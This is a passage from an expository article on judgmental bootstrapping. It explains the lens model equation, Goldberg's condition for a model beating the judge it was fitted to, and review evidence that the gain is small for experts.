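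*Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes an experiment in which rheumatologists judged how severe the disease was in patients at their clinics, and some weeks later judged "paper patients" made up of the same observations. The correlation between the two sets of judgments was .9 in a typical case. Agreement was lower for doctors' judgments of ear infections. A paper patient comes with the symptoms already scored, so a model built this way covers only how a doctor combines observations. Someone still has to examine the patient and decide how swollen the joints are.

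A study of seven livestock judges seems to show a much bigger difference between artificial and natural cases, but much of it may come from having so few judgments of the natural ones. The judges rated the breeding quality of young female pigs, first from 128 written descriptions with 11 uncorrelated cues and then from eight photographs, which they saw twice. By the usual significance tests, they used 10.1 cues on average with the descriptions and 0.9 with the photographs. The original researchers attributed the drop to correlations between the features of real pigs. Beckstead points out that 16 judgments are too few for most effects to reach significance. When he calculated the strength of each effect instead, 35 of the 77 combinations of judge and cue showed a stronger effect with the photographs. Estimates from 16 judgments are very noisy, so this doesn't prove the judges worked the same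 way both times, but it removes most of the reason for thinking they didn't.

### Choosing the judges

Armstrong recommends modelling the people who have been most successful at the task, if they can be identified. He suggests studying at least five experts and perhaps ten, preferably with different backgrounds. For a new shop, these might be a market researcher, a store manager and an estate agent. The analyst should fit a separate model to each person, then take the median of each weight or average the models' predictions. Armstrong says he bases his advice on building models mainly on expert opinion and common practice in the social sciences, so it has much less experimental support than the claim that the models work.

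### Repeated cases and new cases

Armstrong thinks a week between the two ratings of a repeated case is probably long enough for a judge to forget the earlier one. With a much longer gap, the judge's policy may change. In one study that Kirwan and colleagues describe, seven physicians judged identical sets of paper patients a year apart. Their judgments correlated at .70 across the year and at .76 within each occasion, so their policies had hardly changed. A trainee general practitioner, however, changed her policy over six months until it was close to her trainer's. An analyst who treated that change as noise and fitted one equation to all her decisions would describe a policy she no longer used.

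Reliability also shows how much of the equation's error a better model could remove. To allow for noise, which no equation can predict, an analyst divides the correlation between the model and the judgments by the square root of the judge's reliability. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, did so for two people who had rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine cues. For one of them, the correlation was .948 and the reliability .876, which gives a corrected correlation slightly above 1. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the excess is sampling error, and a more complicated model had nothing left to explain. For the other, the correlation was .829 and the reliability .836, which gives a corrected correlation of .907. A weighted sum therefore failed to capture about 18% of the consistent variation in that person's judgments.

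Beckstead considers predicting new cases the true test of any model of a judge. On cases Hoffman had held back, his two equations correlated .937 and .837 with the judgments, almost the same as before.

### What a good fit says about the judge's thinking

A model can predict a judge's decisions almost perfectly without describing how she thinks. Hoffman called such models *paramorphic*, a word he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. He gave the mathematical example of a judge whose ratings fit the formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY). For positive cues, X + Y gives the same answers, so the ratings cannot show which calculation she performs, if either.

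The point also applies to formulas that are not equivalent. Suppose the officer recommends applicants only if their test scores and grades are both high, without adding the two together. If high cues and recommendations are coded as 1, low cues and refusals are coded as 0, and each combination of cues is equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum is −0.25 + 0.5 × test + 0.5 × grades. An applicant who is high on both cues scores 0.75, and everyone else scores 0.25 or less. The equation accounts for only two thirds of the variation in her decisions, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it reproduces them all.

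It usually does not matter for judgmental bootstrapping that a model is paramorphic, because the college only needs the decisions. It may matter for unusual applicants, because two formulas that give the same decisions on every file an analyst has tried can give different decisions for an applicant with an extreme combination of cues.

### Weighted sums against more complicated models

Experts often say they read cues in patterns, so that the meaning of one depends on another. Psychologists call this *configural* judgment. The simplest way to model it is to add an interaction term, a weight multiplied by the product of two cues. Slovic's first broker, for example, saw a high dividend as a good sign in a company with falling profit margins and a bad sign in one with rising margins. In the second case, he explained, the company was probably not investing enough in growth. Without this term,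 a weighted sum has to give dividends the same weight for every company, and that weight would be zero if the two preferences were equally strong.

Interactions added little to the prediction of either broker's ratings. Single cues accounted for 72% of the variation in the first broker's ratings and 80% in the second's, while interactions accounted for 7% and 5%. Slovic thought these figures understated the importance of the interactions because the percentages are based on squared effects, so an effect half as large counts for a quarter as much. When he added up the sizes of the effects without squaring them, interactions made up 27% and 19% of the total. Two of the interactions were also nearly identical in both brokers, which would be surprising if they were due to chance.

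Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, also found a real effect that improved the model's fit only slightly. He reanalysed the judgments of the 29 clinicians in Goldberg's study, who had each rated 861 patients from their scores on 11 test scales. He added to the weighted sum a measure of how widely each patient's scores were scattered. A positive weight on scatter means that a clinician pays most attention to the most disturbed scores. The scatter term was statistically significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians, and larger for experienced clinicians than for trainees. On average it raised R² by only about .01, from roughly .58.

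More complicated models can also predict worse. A counselling psychologist gave a long account of how he judged people's sociability from eight personality scales, with some scales working in pairs and middling scores counting for little. A model built from this description had a corrected correlation of .88 with his judgments, against .91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But the complicated model replaced the simple terms instead of adding to them, so its lower correlation shows that this description was wrong but doesn't rule out his using other patterns. In Ogilvie's thesis, models with configural terms fitted most judges best, but there was no regularity in which terms helped, and Ogilvie acknowledged that they might therefore be spurious.

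A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and it suits judges who apply cut-offs or make yes-or-no decisions. Kirwan and colleagues show such rules for two doctors diagnosing ear infections from the look of the eardrum. One question, whether the eardrum was red, matched 91% of the first doctor's diagnoses. The second doctor's rule also included pink eardrums and visible blood vessels as signs of infection, and matched 88%. A short rule is easier to explain to a colleague than a list of weights. But a tree with few branches can produce only a few different scores, so it is a poor choice for the officer's ratings out of 10.

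The choice of model depends largely on how many judgments the analyst has. Giving every pair of 11 cues its own interaction term adds 55 weights, which is far too many to estimate from 80 judgments but reasonable with several thousand. Neural networks can fit almost any pattern but generally need even more judgments. With the 50 to 100 cases that one expert can rate in an afternoon, the safest choice is usually a weighted sum, perhaps with one or two interactions that the expert has described and that improve predictions on new cases.

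Omitting a term that barely improves the average fit can still cause serious mistakes. If the officer rejects everyone who has forged a transcript, and one applicant in 500 has done so, a term for forgery will hardly change R², but without it the model will recommend forgers with high scores. As with Meehl's broken leg, it is better to write such a rule down separately than to rely on a regression to find it.

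### The weights judges say they use

Asking the officer for her weights would be quicker than fitting them, but a person can evidently follow a simple policy very consistently without being able to describe it. Researchers usually ask a judge to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one mattered. Of Hoffman's two judges of intelligence, the one whom the equation predicted less well gave points that closely matched the fitted weights. The other's judgments were almost perfectly predictable, but the points this judge gave differed considerably from the fitted weights on three of the nine cues.

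The rheumatologists in Kirwan and colleagues' review did worse. Their own statements of their policies accounted for 34% of the variation in their judgments, even though they gave these statements after judging all the cases. Fitted equations accounted for 88% on a new set of patients. That figure is surprisingly high, because equations normally do worse on new cases, and those for 89 rheumatologists had accounted for only 73% on the original ones. The new patients may have been easier to tell apart, but that would hardly explain the 54-point gap between the equations and the doctors' own statements. Two of these specialists shared a clinic and believed that they judged patients in much the same way, but their fitted weights showed that one relied heavily on the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it.

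How much insight judges seem to have also depends on how the analyst measures a cue's importance. Slovic's first broker looked very self-aware on a measure based on the size of each effect, and much less so on one based on squared effects. Regression weights can also mislead, because a cue can get a large weight even if the judge didn't use it. In an example from Hoffman, one cue correlates .40 with the judgments, a second correlates zero with them, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. The regression weights, rescaled to a common unit, are .80 and −.57. The second weight would be the same if the judge had never seen that cue. Hoffman proposed multiplying each rescaled weight by the cue's correlation with the judgments and dividing by R², which gives 1 for the first cue and 0 for the second. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the ordinary unscaled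 weight, because that weight should stay the same when the correlations between cues change.

People may also know more about their policies than they can express by assigning points to cues. Reilly and Doherty showed students several sets of fitted weights and asked them to pick their own, which 7 of 11 did in one study and 35 of 77 in another. Beckstead objects that the displays showed a zero for every cue that failed a significance test, and most students said they had looked for the zeros. The size a weight needed to avoid being shown as zero varied from student to student. This makes the success rates hard to interpret, although remembering which cues one ignored is surely a kind of insight.

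Stated weights can be good enough for predicting outcomes even if they describe the judge badly. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, six people learned over 11 days to judge the "worth" of ellipses from their size, shape and colour, and saw the correct answer after every trial. Models that used their stated weights correlated .89 on average with the true worth, the same as models with fitted weights. These people had only three cues and far more feedback than a rheumatologist gets. Armstrong takes the result as evidence that accuracy does not depend much on the exact weights.

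Fitted weights seem more useful when two experts want to know why they disagree. Kirwan and colleagues describe two clinicians selecting patients for an international trial who had already agreed on the entry criteria, but whose judgments correlated at .63. After they discussed their decisions case by case for an hour, the correlation was .64. After they spent another hour looking at graphs of each other's fitted weights, it rose to .76. This is slight evidence, because there were only two clinicians and the second discussion built on the first.

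## Why the model can be more accurate than the judge

When a college replaces its admissions officer with a model of her, it loses whatever in her ratings the model does not reproduce. Some of that is noise, such as the effect of a headache. Some may be good judgment, such as extra credit for an applicant whose essay mentions that he worked nights throughout his last year of school. The model predicts first-year grades better than the officer does if removing the noise helps accuracy more than losing the good judgment hurts it. Psychologists have an equation for this balance, which grew out of research on visual perception.

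### The lens model

People infer the size of a distant object from cues such as the image on the retina, and each cue is an imperfect guide. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared the cues to a lens between the object and the observer. He took the analogy from his colleague Fritz Heider and made it quantitative, according to *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025). One side of the lens represents how the cues relate to the object, and the other represents how they relate to the observer's judgment.

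Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was .47. That figure alone does not show whether the psychologists used the four features badly or the features held little information about intelligence. In 1964 Hammond and two colleagues published an equation that separates these possibilities, and Tucker recast it the same year into the form researchers now use.

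To apply it to the officer, an analyst fits an actuarial formula to past students' grades and a model to her ratings of the same students, with the same cues in both. Four correlations then account for her validity:

- **Predictability of the criterion (Re)** is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the students' actual grades. It is low if grades depend mostly on things that are not among the cues.
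- **Knowledge of the cues (G)** is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's scores. It is high if the officer's weights rank students much as the best weights would.
- **Linear consistency (Rs)** is the correlation between the model's scores and the officer's actual ratings.
- **Knowledge outside the linear model (C)** is the correlation between the errors of the two equations. It is positive if the students whom the officer rates higher than her model does, like the one who worked nights, also tend to get better grades than the formula predicts.

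The officer's validity, ra, is then

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The proof splits each rating into a part that the model predicts and a remainder, and each grade into a part that the formula predicts and a remainder. Rescaling ratings and grades to a variance of 1 makes their correlation equal to their covariance. The predicted parts have standard deviations of Rs and Re and a correlation of G, so their covariance is the first term. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1−Rs²) and √(1−Re²) and a correlation of C, so their covariance is the second. There are no other terms because regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with any weighted sum of them.

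The model's scores have no remainder, so their correlation with the grades is simply G·Re. Subtracting the officer's validity from this gives the condition that Goldberg derived in 1970. The model is more valid than the judge if

G·Re·(1−Rs) > C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from her own linear policy, and the right side is the accuracy she gains from those departures.

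### A worked example

Suppose G, Re and Rs are all .80. These values are realistic, since each is within .01 of the average that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found across 259 judgment tasks. If C is zero, the officer's validity is .80 × .80 × .80 = .51 and the model's is .80 × .80 = .64. Each increase of .10 in C adds .036 to the officer's validity but does not change the model's, so she matches the model when C reaches about .36.

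The next table changes one term at a time and leaves the other two at .80.

| Term changed | Officer's validity if C = 0 | Model's validity | C at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .51 | .64 | .36 |
| Rs = .60 | .38 | .64 | .53 |
| Rs = .95 | .61 | .64 | .17 |
| Re = .50 | .32 | .40 | .15 |
| Re = .95 | .61 | .76 | .81 |
| G = .40 | .26 | .32 | .18 |

The last column comes from rearranging Goldberg's condition:

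C = G × Re/√(1−Re²) × √[(1−Rs)/(1+Rs)]

As Rs approaches 1, the officer's ratings become identical to the model's scores and the gain disappears. The gain also shrinks when the cues predict grades poorly. The formula then leaves more of the variation in grades unexplained, so even a slight ability to predict the unexplained part can make the officer more accurate than the model. If the cues predicted grades perfectly, the formula would leave nothing unexplained, and a model would be more accurate than any officer whose ratings had positive validity and some inconsistency.

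When G is negative, consistency lowers validity instead of raising it. If G is −.20 and C is zero, the officer's validity is −.13 and the model's is −.16, because the model applies a mistaken policy more consistently than she does. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers, who were biased against surprising new findings in several experiments. He remarks that researchers with such findings should hope the review system is unreliable.

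Goldberg's data include cases on both sides of the condition. His 29 clinicians judged 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Over all the patients, the average clinician lost about .07 of validity by departing from a linear policy and recovered about .05 through C, so the models were slightly more accurate, at .31 against .28. In one of the seven samples, with 181 patients, the judges were more accurate than their models, at .20 against .13. In that sample, G was only .24, which left the models little valid policy to apply consistently, and C was .19, the highest of the seven.

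C can be positive because judges use cues that the analyst has not coded, or because they use the coded cues in a nonlinear way. Karelaia and Hogarth found evidence of uncoded cues. C averaged .13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues, and .03 where researchers gave them the values. Part of that difference may be artificial, because many laboratory papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases. They also found that models had a smaller advantage over more experienced judges, perhaps because people learn things from experience that a weighted sum cannot express.

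Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) combined the equation with results from many studies and concluded that a model will improve judgments slightly under "almost any realistic task conditions". On this view, people can use the method "blindly" where they have no outcome records. That is a reasonable bet, but an analyst without outcome records can measure only Rs, not G, Re or C. She therefore cannot tell whether her judges resemble most of Goldberg's samples or the one in which the model's validity was a third lower than the judges'.

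### Linear consistency and reliability

Many researchers call Rs "consistency", and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) defines it as the reliability of a person's judgments. But Rs measures how closely judgments follow a weighted sum, while reliability measures how closely they follow the same person's earlier judgments.

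The officer in the earlier example, who recommends applicants only when both their test scores and their grades are high, can be perfectly reliable. Her Rs is still only .82, because the best weighted sum accounts for two thirds of the variation in her decisions. If students succeed only when both cues are high, she is right every time, while the model's scores have a validity of .82. An analyst who mistook her low Rs for a sign of noise and replaced her with the model would get a poor substitute, unless the analyst also added a cut-off to the model's scores.

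Measuring both reliability and Rs shows how much of what the model discards is noise. Suppose the officer rates a set of files twice and the ratings correlate .81. If the noise is independent and equally large on both occasions, 81% of the variance in her ratings is consistent and 19% is noise. The .81 is not squared because both sets of ratings contain noise, so their correlation already equals the consistent share. An Rs of .80 must be squared, which means that the weighted sum accounts for 64% of the variance.

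| Part of the officer's ratings | Share of variance | Does the model keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of the cues | 64% | Yes |
| Consistent, but missed by the weighted sum | 17% | No |
| Noise | 19% | No |

Discarding the 19% cannot reduce accuracy, except by chance in a small sample, because noise is unrelated to how the students turn out. The 17%, however, has some basis in the file. It may contain the officer's reading of essays or a sound rule about unusual combinations of cues, which would be useful to keep, but it may equally contain a fondness for applicants who row, which the college would do better without.

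C is the correlation for the officer's whole remainder, more than half of which is noise. For her to match her model, C must reach .36, so the 17% that is uncaptured judgment would have to correlate about .52 with whatever the actuarial formula fails to predict. That is a demanding standard, though a judge with good private information might meet it.

The college could also remove the noise without fitting a model, by having the officer rate every file many times and averaging the results, if she could forget each rating before making the next. The average keeps the 17%. Its validity is the validity of her single ratings divided by .90, the square root of her reliability. When C is zero, that is .57, still below the model's .64, because the 17% is then unrelated to grades and only adds variation. The average becomes more accurate than the model once C passes about .18, while her single ratings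 do so only once C passes .36.

Something similar happened when Goldberg averaged the judgments of all 29 clinicians to form a *composite judge*. Averaging cancelled much of their noise, and Rs rose from .77 for the typical clinician to .89 for the composite. C also rose, from .08 to .13. The composite had a validity of .35 and its model .33, so with much of the noise gone, the model no longer improved on the judgments. Averaging over different people also cancels consistent personal quirks, so the comparison with one officer's repeated ratings is only approximate.

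A model removes noise only from the way a judge combines cues, so a careless reading of a teacher's letter will also affect the model's score. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) likewise lists how reliably forecasters acquire information separately from how reliably they process it.

G on its own is an unsafe measure of how much the officer knows. In simulations, Leipold et al. found that the usual estimate of G can be badly biased when the regressions omit cues or interactions, or use the wrong shape for a relationship. This bias does not affect the product G·Re, which is the correlation between the model's scores and the grades in the cases used for fitting. A high G also need not mean that the weights are well chosen, since weights that merely have the right signs often produce one.

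### What the comparison leaves out

The lens model equation concerns correlations, which ignore errors of scale as well as uniform bias. Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, show two sets of judgments that both correlate perfectly with the truth, although one varies three times as widely as the other. They recommend a *skill score* that the meteorologist Murphy developed. It is 1 for perfect judgments, 0 for judgments with the same mean squared error as always giving the average outcome, and negative for anything worse. It can be written as

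skill = r² − (r − s_Y/s_O)² − [(mean judgment − mean outcome)/s_O]²

where r is the correlation, and s_Y and s_O are the standard deviations of the judgments and the outcomes. The second term penalises judgments that vary too much or too little, and the third penalises uniform bias.

On this measure, the invented officer's model does much better than the correlations suggest. Suppose C is zero and she predicts grades directly, with predictions that have the same average and spread as the grades themselves. Her skill score is .02, while the model's is .38. The model's predictions vary only 80% as much as hers, so they include fewer extreme, wrong forecasts. The college could get part of this improvement without a model by moving all her predictions towards the average, which would raise her skill score to as much as .26. Neither the model nor this adjustment corrects uniform bias. The model's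 predictions have the same average as the ones it was fitted to, so if hers are all half a standard deviation too low, both skill scores fall by .25.

Karelaia and Hogarth point out another assumption, that errors in either direction are equally bad and that the harm grows with the square of the error. This is false for the psychologist at the suicide prevention centre, because underrating the risk to a caller who is in danger is far worse than overrating the risk to one who is not. A model with a higher validity than his could still be more dangerous if it missed the few callers whose risk he recognised from their voices.

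The equation is exact only for the cases on which the analyst fitted both regressions. On new cases, a model loses accuracy because it was partly fitted to chance patterns in the old ones, a problem that doesn't affect the judge. Goldberg measured this effect in the sample of 200 patients whom his clinicians judged most accurately. Models fitted to all 200 were more accurate than all 29 clinicians, by an average of .05. When he fitted 11 weights to only 33 patients and tested the models on the other 167, the average advantage fell to .01, and 62% of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled.

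Those 167 patients came from the same setting as the 33. A model's accuracy may change more when someone uses it elsewhere, because how well a judge's policy works depends on the cases as well as on the judge. The same clinicians read the same 11 test scales in all seven of Goldberg's samples, but their average G ranged from .24 to .77.

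## How much accuracy the model gains in experiments

Goldberg tested his condition on data that Paul Meehl had collected on 861 patients, 47% of them diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. The 11 test scores came from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire widely used in psychiatry. Clinicians believed that the difference between the two groups lay in the pattern of a patient's scores, so a weighted sum of the individual scores seemed likely to work poorly.

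Meehl recruited 29 clinical psychologists who differed in training and experience. Each sorted the patients from each hospital or clinic into 11 steps, from least to most psychotic, with a fixed share of the patients in each step. The validities below are correlations with the diagnoses.

| Predictor | Validity | Correct diagnoses per 100 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores | .46 | 70 |
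| A simple actuarial formula | .44 | 69 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 | 68 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 | 66 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | .35 | 65 |
| Model of that average | .33 | 64 |
| Typical model | .31 | 63 |
| Typical clinician | .28 | 61 |
| Least accurate model | .16 | 56 |
| Least accurate clinician | .14 | 56 |

The last column is a rough conversion. It assumes that the two groups of patients have bell-shaped distributions of scores with equal spread, and it treats every score above the midpoint as a diagnosis of psychosis. On these assumptions, replacing the typical clinician with a model gives one to two more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, and replacing the clinician with an actuarial formula gives about eight more.

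The gain was small but consistent. The models of 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%) were more valid than the clinicians themselves. The largest gain in validity was .07 and the largest loss was .01. The gain was at least as large for better clinicians as for worse ones, averaging .034 for the 14 most accurate and .021 for the 14 least accurate.

Goldberg calculated that 25 wins out of 29 would be very unlikely by chance. His calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because all 29 clinicians rated the same patients, so whatever made a weighted sum work well for these patients helped all the models. Results varied much more between hospitals than between clinicians. The average gain ranged from −.07 in one sample to .10 in another, and models did better in five of the seven samples.

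The gains in the seven samples average only .016 when weighted by the number of patients, compared with .028 when Goldberg pooled all the patients. The sorting rule may explain part of the difference. Clinicians had to spread each hospital's patients over the same 11 steps, so they could not rate one hospital's patients as more disturbed overall than another's. A model's scores could differ overall between hospitals, which would have helped the models in the pooled comparison because the share of psychotic patients ranged from 37% to 64% across the samples.

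When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% were still more valid than their clinicians. This fell to 79% when he fitted them to 215 or 123 patients, and to 72% with 86 patients, a tenth of the total. Even with 86, the average gain in validity was .02. About 100 ratings from an expert are therefore enough to get most of the benefit, at least with 11 cues and a task like this one.

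### Averaging clinicians instead of modelling them

The composite judge, listed in the table as the average of all 29 clinicians, was more valid than the typical model. In four of the seven samples, it was also at least as valid as its own model. Goldberg concluded that pooling several people's judgments may generally improve accuracy more than modelling one person does.

Few people are needed for this. If the ratings of any two clinicians correlate ρ on average and the typical clinician has a validity of r, the average of n clinicians has a validity of about

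r / √(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

Goldberg's validity figures for one clinician (.28) and for the average of 29 (.35) imply that ρ, the average correlation between clinicians' judgments, was about .63. The average of two clinicians would then have a validity of .31, the same as a model of one clinician, and the average of three would reach .32. A hospital with two psychologists could therefore gain as much accuracy as modelling provides by having both judge every profile and averaging their judgments.

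Pooling experts' judgments doubles the work, and the hospital has to pay for it again with each new patient. A model takes none of the experts' time once an analyst has fitted it. In Goldberg's data, a model of the composite judgment kept most of the improvement from pooling. Pooling the experts' own judgments is still worthwhile if there are few cases or if a small gain in accuracy matters a great deal.

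Modeling the best clinician would be better still, and that model might come close to an actuarial formula. Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best clinician without using the diagnoses. The clinicians' linear consistency (Rs) was unrelated to their accuracy. Agreement with the composite was more informative. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the composite did about as well as the composite, while models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. Picking the clinician who agrees most with the others is therefore a safe choice, but it excludes any clinician who disagrees with the others and is right.

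### Committees, students, loan officers and factories

Models gained more accuracy over the judges in admissions decisions than in psychiatric diagnosis. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists a gain of .06 in validity for the Oregon admissions committee that Dawes studied in 1971, based on 111 students and four cues. Measured against the faculty's later ratings of the students, the committee's validity was .19 and its model's was about .25.

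The committee may have done poorly partly because it chose the students. Faculty members can rate only students who enrolled, and if a committee admits the applicants it likes best, its own ratings of those students vary little. This lowers the committee's validity more than its model's. In the earlier example of an officer with a validity of .51 and a model with .64, suppose the college admits the 30% of applicants whom she rates highest. Among those students, her validity falls to about .29 and the model's to about .52. The gain rises from .13 to .23, although neither the officer nor the model has changed.

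Wiggins and Kohen avoided this problem in another experiment from 1971, because their judges had no part in admitting anyone. They gave 98 graduate students in psychology the files of 110 other graduate students, with ten cues in each, and asked them to predict first-year grades. The average gain was .17, one of the largest on record. When Wiggins and other colleagues repeated the experiment with 41 judges and 90 files, the gain was .06. The models did better in both experiments, but the gains differed too much for any one study to be a reliable guide to their size.

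The best-known result against the method came from Libby in 1976. He gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 large companies and asked them to predict which companies had gone bankrupt. According to Dawes's 1979 article, 77% of the officers were more accurate than their models. Goldberg obtained the data and pointed out that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After rescaling the ratios, he found that 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

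To see why the scale matters, suppose most companies hold between 50 cents and two dollars in liquid assets for every dollar they owe soon, and one company holds 20 dollars. A loan officer will see a great difference between 50 cents and two dollars, but hardly any between two dollars and 20, since both companies can pay. A weighted sum makes the second difference count 12 times as much as the first. To avoid an absurd prediction for the one rich company, the regression gives the ratio a small weight, which makes the model insensitive to differences among the others. On a scale that compresses large values, the same equation can match the officer's judgments much more closely.

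Goldberg rescaled the ratios after Libby had published a result that contradicted his own, which is a reason for some suspicion. But an analyst could have discovered that the ratios needed rescaling without knowing which companies failed, because a better scale should also improve the prediction of the officers' judgments. The dispute doesn't refute the general claim, but it shows that a careless choice of scale can cancel the whole benefit. The benefit was small even in Goldberg's version of the data, where Kaufmann and Wittmann give the average gain as .03.

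Bowman wanted to replace factory managers' decisions about production and employment with the managers' own average rules. Such decisions are judged by how much they cost, so the results cannot be combined with the correlations from the other experiments. Armstrong counts three studies in which models of this kind improved companies' production decisions. He also cites an experiment by Moskowitz and Miller in which combining several people's models improved decisions in a simulated production system. This evidence is encouraging but limited.

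### Averages over many studies

Armstrong found 11 comparisons of forecasts in psychology, education, personnel, marketing and finance. The model was more accurate than the judges in eight and less accurate in one, and two were ties. He calls the gains "generally substantial", but Hardy and colleagues, citing the same review, call them modest. The larger reviews that followed support "modest" for most professional judges.

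In a 2007 working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth averaged results from 78 papers covering 259 combinations of task and setting and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges had an average validity of .55 and their models .64, a gain of .09. (Their 2008 article covers 249 settings, so its averages may differ.) The gain depended on the kind of task, as the working paper's averages below show.

| Setting | Average gain |
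|---|---|
| Laboratory | .10 |
| Field | .06 |
| Researchers gave the judges the cue values | .10 |
| Judges had to find or assess the cues | .05 |
| Uncorrelated cues | .11 |
| Highly correlated cues | .04 |

Most real work resembles the rows with the smaller gains. An admissions officer, for example, reads letters and essays as well as numbers, and applicants with good test scores tend to have good grades. More than 200 of the 259 settings were laboratory tasks, where researchers often built the criterion from the cues, so judges could not know anything useful beyond them. The average gain of .09 therefore probably overstates what an organisation would gain.

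Karelaia and Hogarth also did not test the models on new cases, and they say that only such a test can really establish a model's validity. When a model is fitted to few cases, most of the gain can disappear, as it did when Goldberg fitted his models to only 33 patients.

Kaufmann and Wittmann chose studies closer to real decisions and excluded those in which judges received feedback or could learn the task. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges or groups. The average gain was .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The two reviews share many experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

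The average conceals a wide spread, as a selection of their tasks shows.

| Judges | What they judged | Model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 103 students, in four groups | Runners' marathon times | .16 to .24 |
| 123 intensive-care physicians | Patients' blood circulation | .05 |
| 20 teachers | Young children's reading and vocabulary scores | .04 |
| 38 security analysts | Returns on securities | .03 |
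| 2 expert and 2 student forecasters | Temperature and precipitation | .00 |
| 40 general practitioners | Whether to prescribe an antidepressant | −.05 |
| 6 polygraph interpreters | Which suspects had committed a theft | −.06 |
| 16 insurance managers | Which salesmen would succeed | −.08 |
| 10 clinicians | Patients' intelligence, from inkblot tests | −.17 and −.14 |

Kaufmann and Wittmann write that models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks. Their list of differences, given to two decimals, has 35 gains, 6 zeros and 11 losses, so the 42 seems to include ties. Models are usually more accurate, but they were less accurate in about a fifth of these tasks.

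Some of the losses may be due to chance. The polygraph interpreters judged only 30 records each, and the clinicians who did better than their models at judging intelligence from inkblots saw only 30 patients. In the older study that Hammond used, ten clinicians made almost the same judgment about 78 patients, and the models gained .05. An organisation considering the method would learn more from a trial on its own cases than from the result for the most similar task on the list.

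Kaufmann and Wittmann's review also includes Goldberg's clinicians, though apparently only some of his samples. It lists 29 clinicians who rated 77 and 181 personality profiles, with data from a later publication by Einhorn. Those numbers match two of Goldberg's seven samples, including the one where the models did worst. The result for his data is therefore less favourable in the review than in his own article.

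The gain also varied with the kind of criterion. It averaged .08 for objective outcomes, such as a share price, .07 for test scores, and .03 for criteria that were themselves somebody's judgment. Researchers have tested the method far less often against judgments than against objective outcomes. Only four tasks and 76 judges fall in the judgment group, and the confidence interval runs from −.19 to .25, so it is unclear whether models do worse there.

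### Whether experts gain less than novices

Both reviews found much larger gains for novices than for experts. In the working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, the average gain was .11 for novices, .05 for people with some training and .01 for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann report gains of .12 for novices (interval .03 to .20) and .03 for experts (interval −.07 to .10). The interval for experts includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gain for them.

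The .03 also looks slightly too high. Kaufmann and Wittmann report expert gains of .01 in medicine, .02 in business, .04 in education, .03 in psychology and zero in other fields. Weighted by the number of experts, these average just under .02. The middle of the confidence interval is .015, and the overall average of .07 fits the lower figure better. A gain of .01 or .02 for the average expert would agree well with Karelaia and Hogarth.

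Kaufmann and Wittmann still argue that the method helps experts. They cite a different interval, which describes how much the true gain varies from one task to another. It runs from .03 to .03 and so excludes zero. But that interval does not measure uncertainty about the average gain, so it cannot show that the average is above zero. It also implies that the true gain is identical in every task, which is implausible when the observed gains range from −.19 to .73. Their calculation allowed for so much chance variation that it would have hidden even large differences between tasks.

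The novices' average gain of .12 has a different weakness, since nearly three quarters of it comes from three studies. Their judges were Wiggins and Kohen's graduate students, the students who estimated marathon times, and eight students who predicted other students' test and attitude scores from interviews or written profiles. The last study's gains on its four tasks were .73, .67, .29 and .01. The first two are hard to believe, and Kaufmann and Wittmann note that Camerer had put the figure for this study at .08. Without the three studies, the novices' average is about .05.

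If the model does gain less over experts than over novices, part of the reason may be that experts have more knowledge that the linear model doesn't capture. This knowledge (C) averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. The experts' tasks were also less predictable from the cues, which reduces the gain. But after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for predictability, linear consistency and C, the gain was still .02 or .03 smaller with each step up in expertise.

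Experts and novices seldom did the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the people rather than the tasks. Students mostly judged written profiles in laboratories, while experts mostly worked on problems from their own jobs. Kaufmann and Wittmann know of only one study that gave both groups the same tasks, the weather forecasting study in the table above. It had two experts and two students, and the models were no more accurate than any of them. The clearest test would be to have many people with different levels of training judge the same cases.

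A model is therefore most likely to improve on judges who are new to the work. A model of a good expert will probably be about as accurate as the expert. It can still be useful, because it costs almost nothing to run and lets an organisation apply the expert's policy to thousands of cases when experts are scarce.

### The larger, corrected estimate

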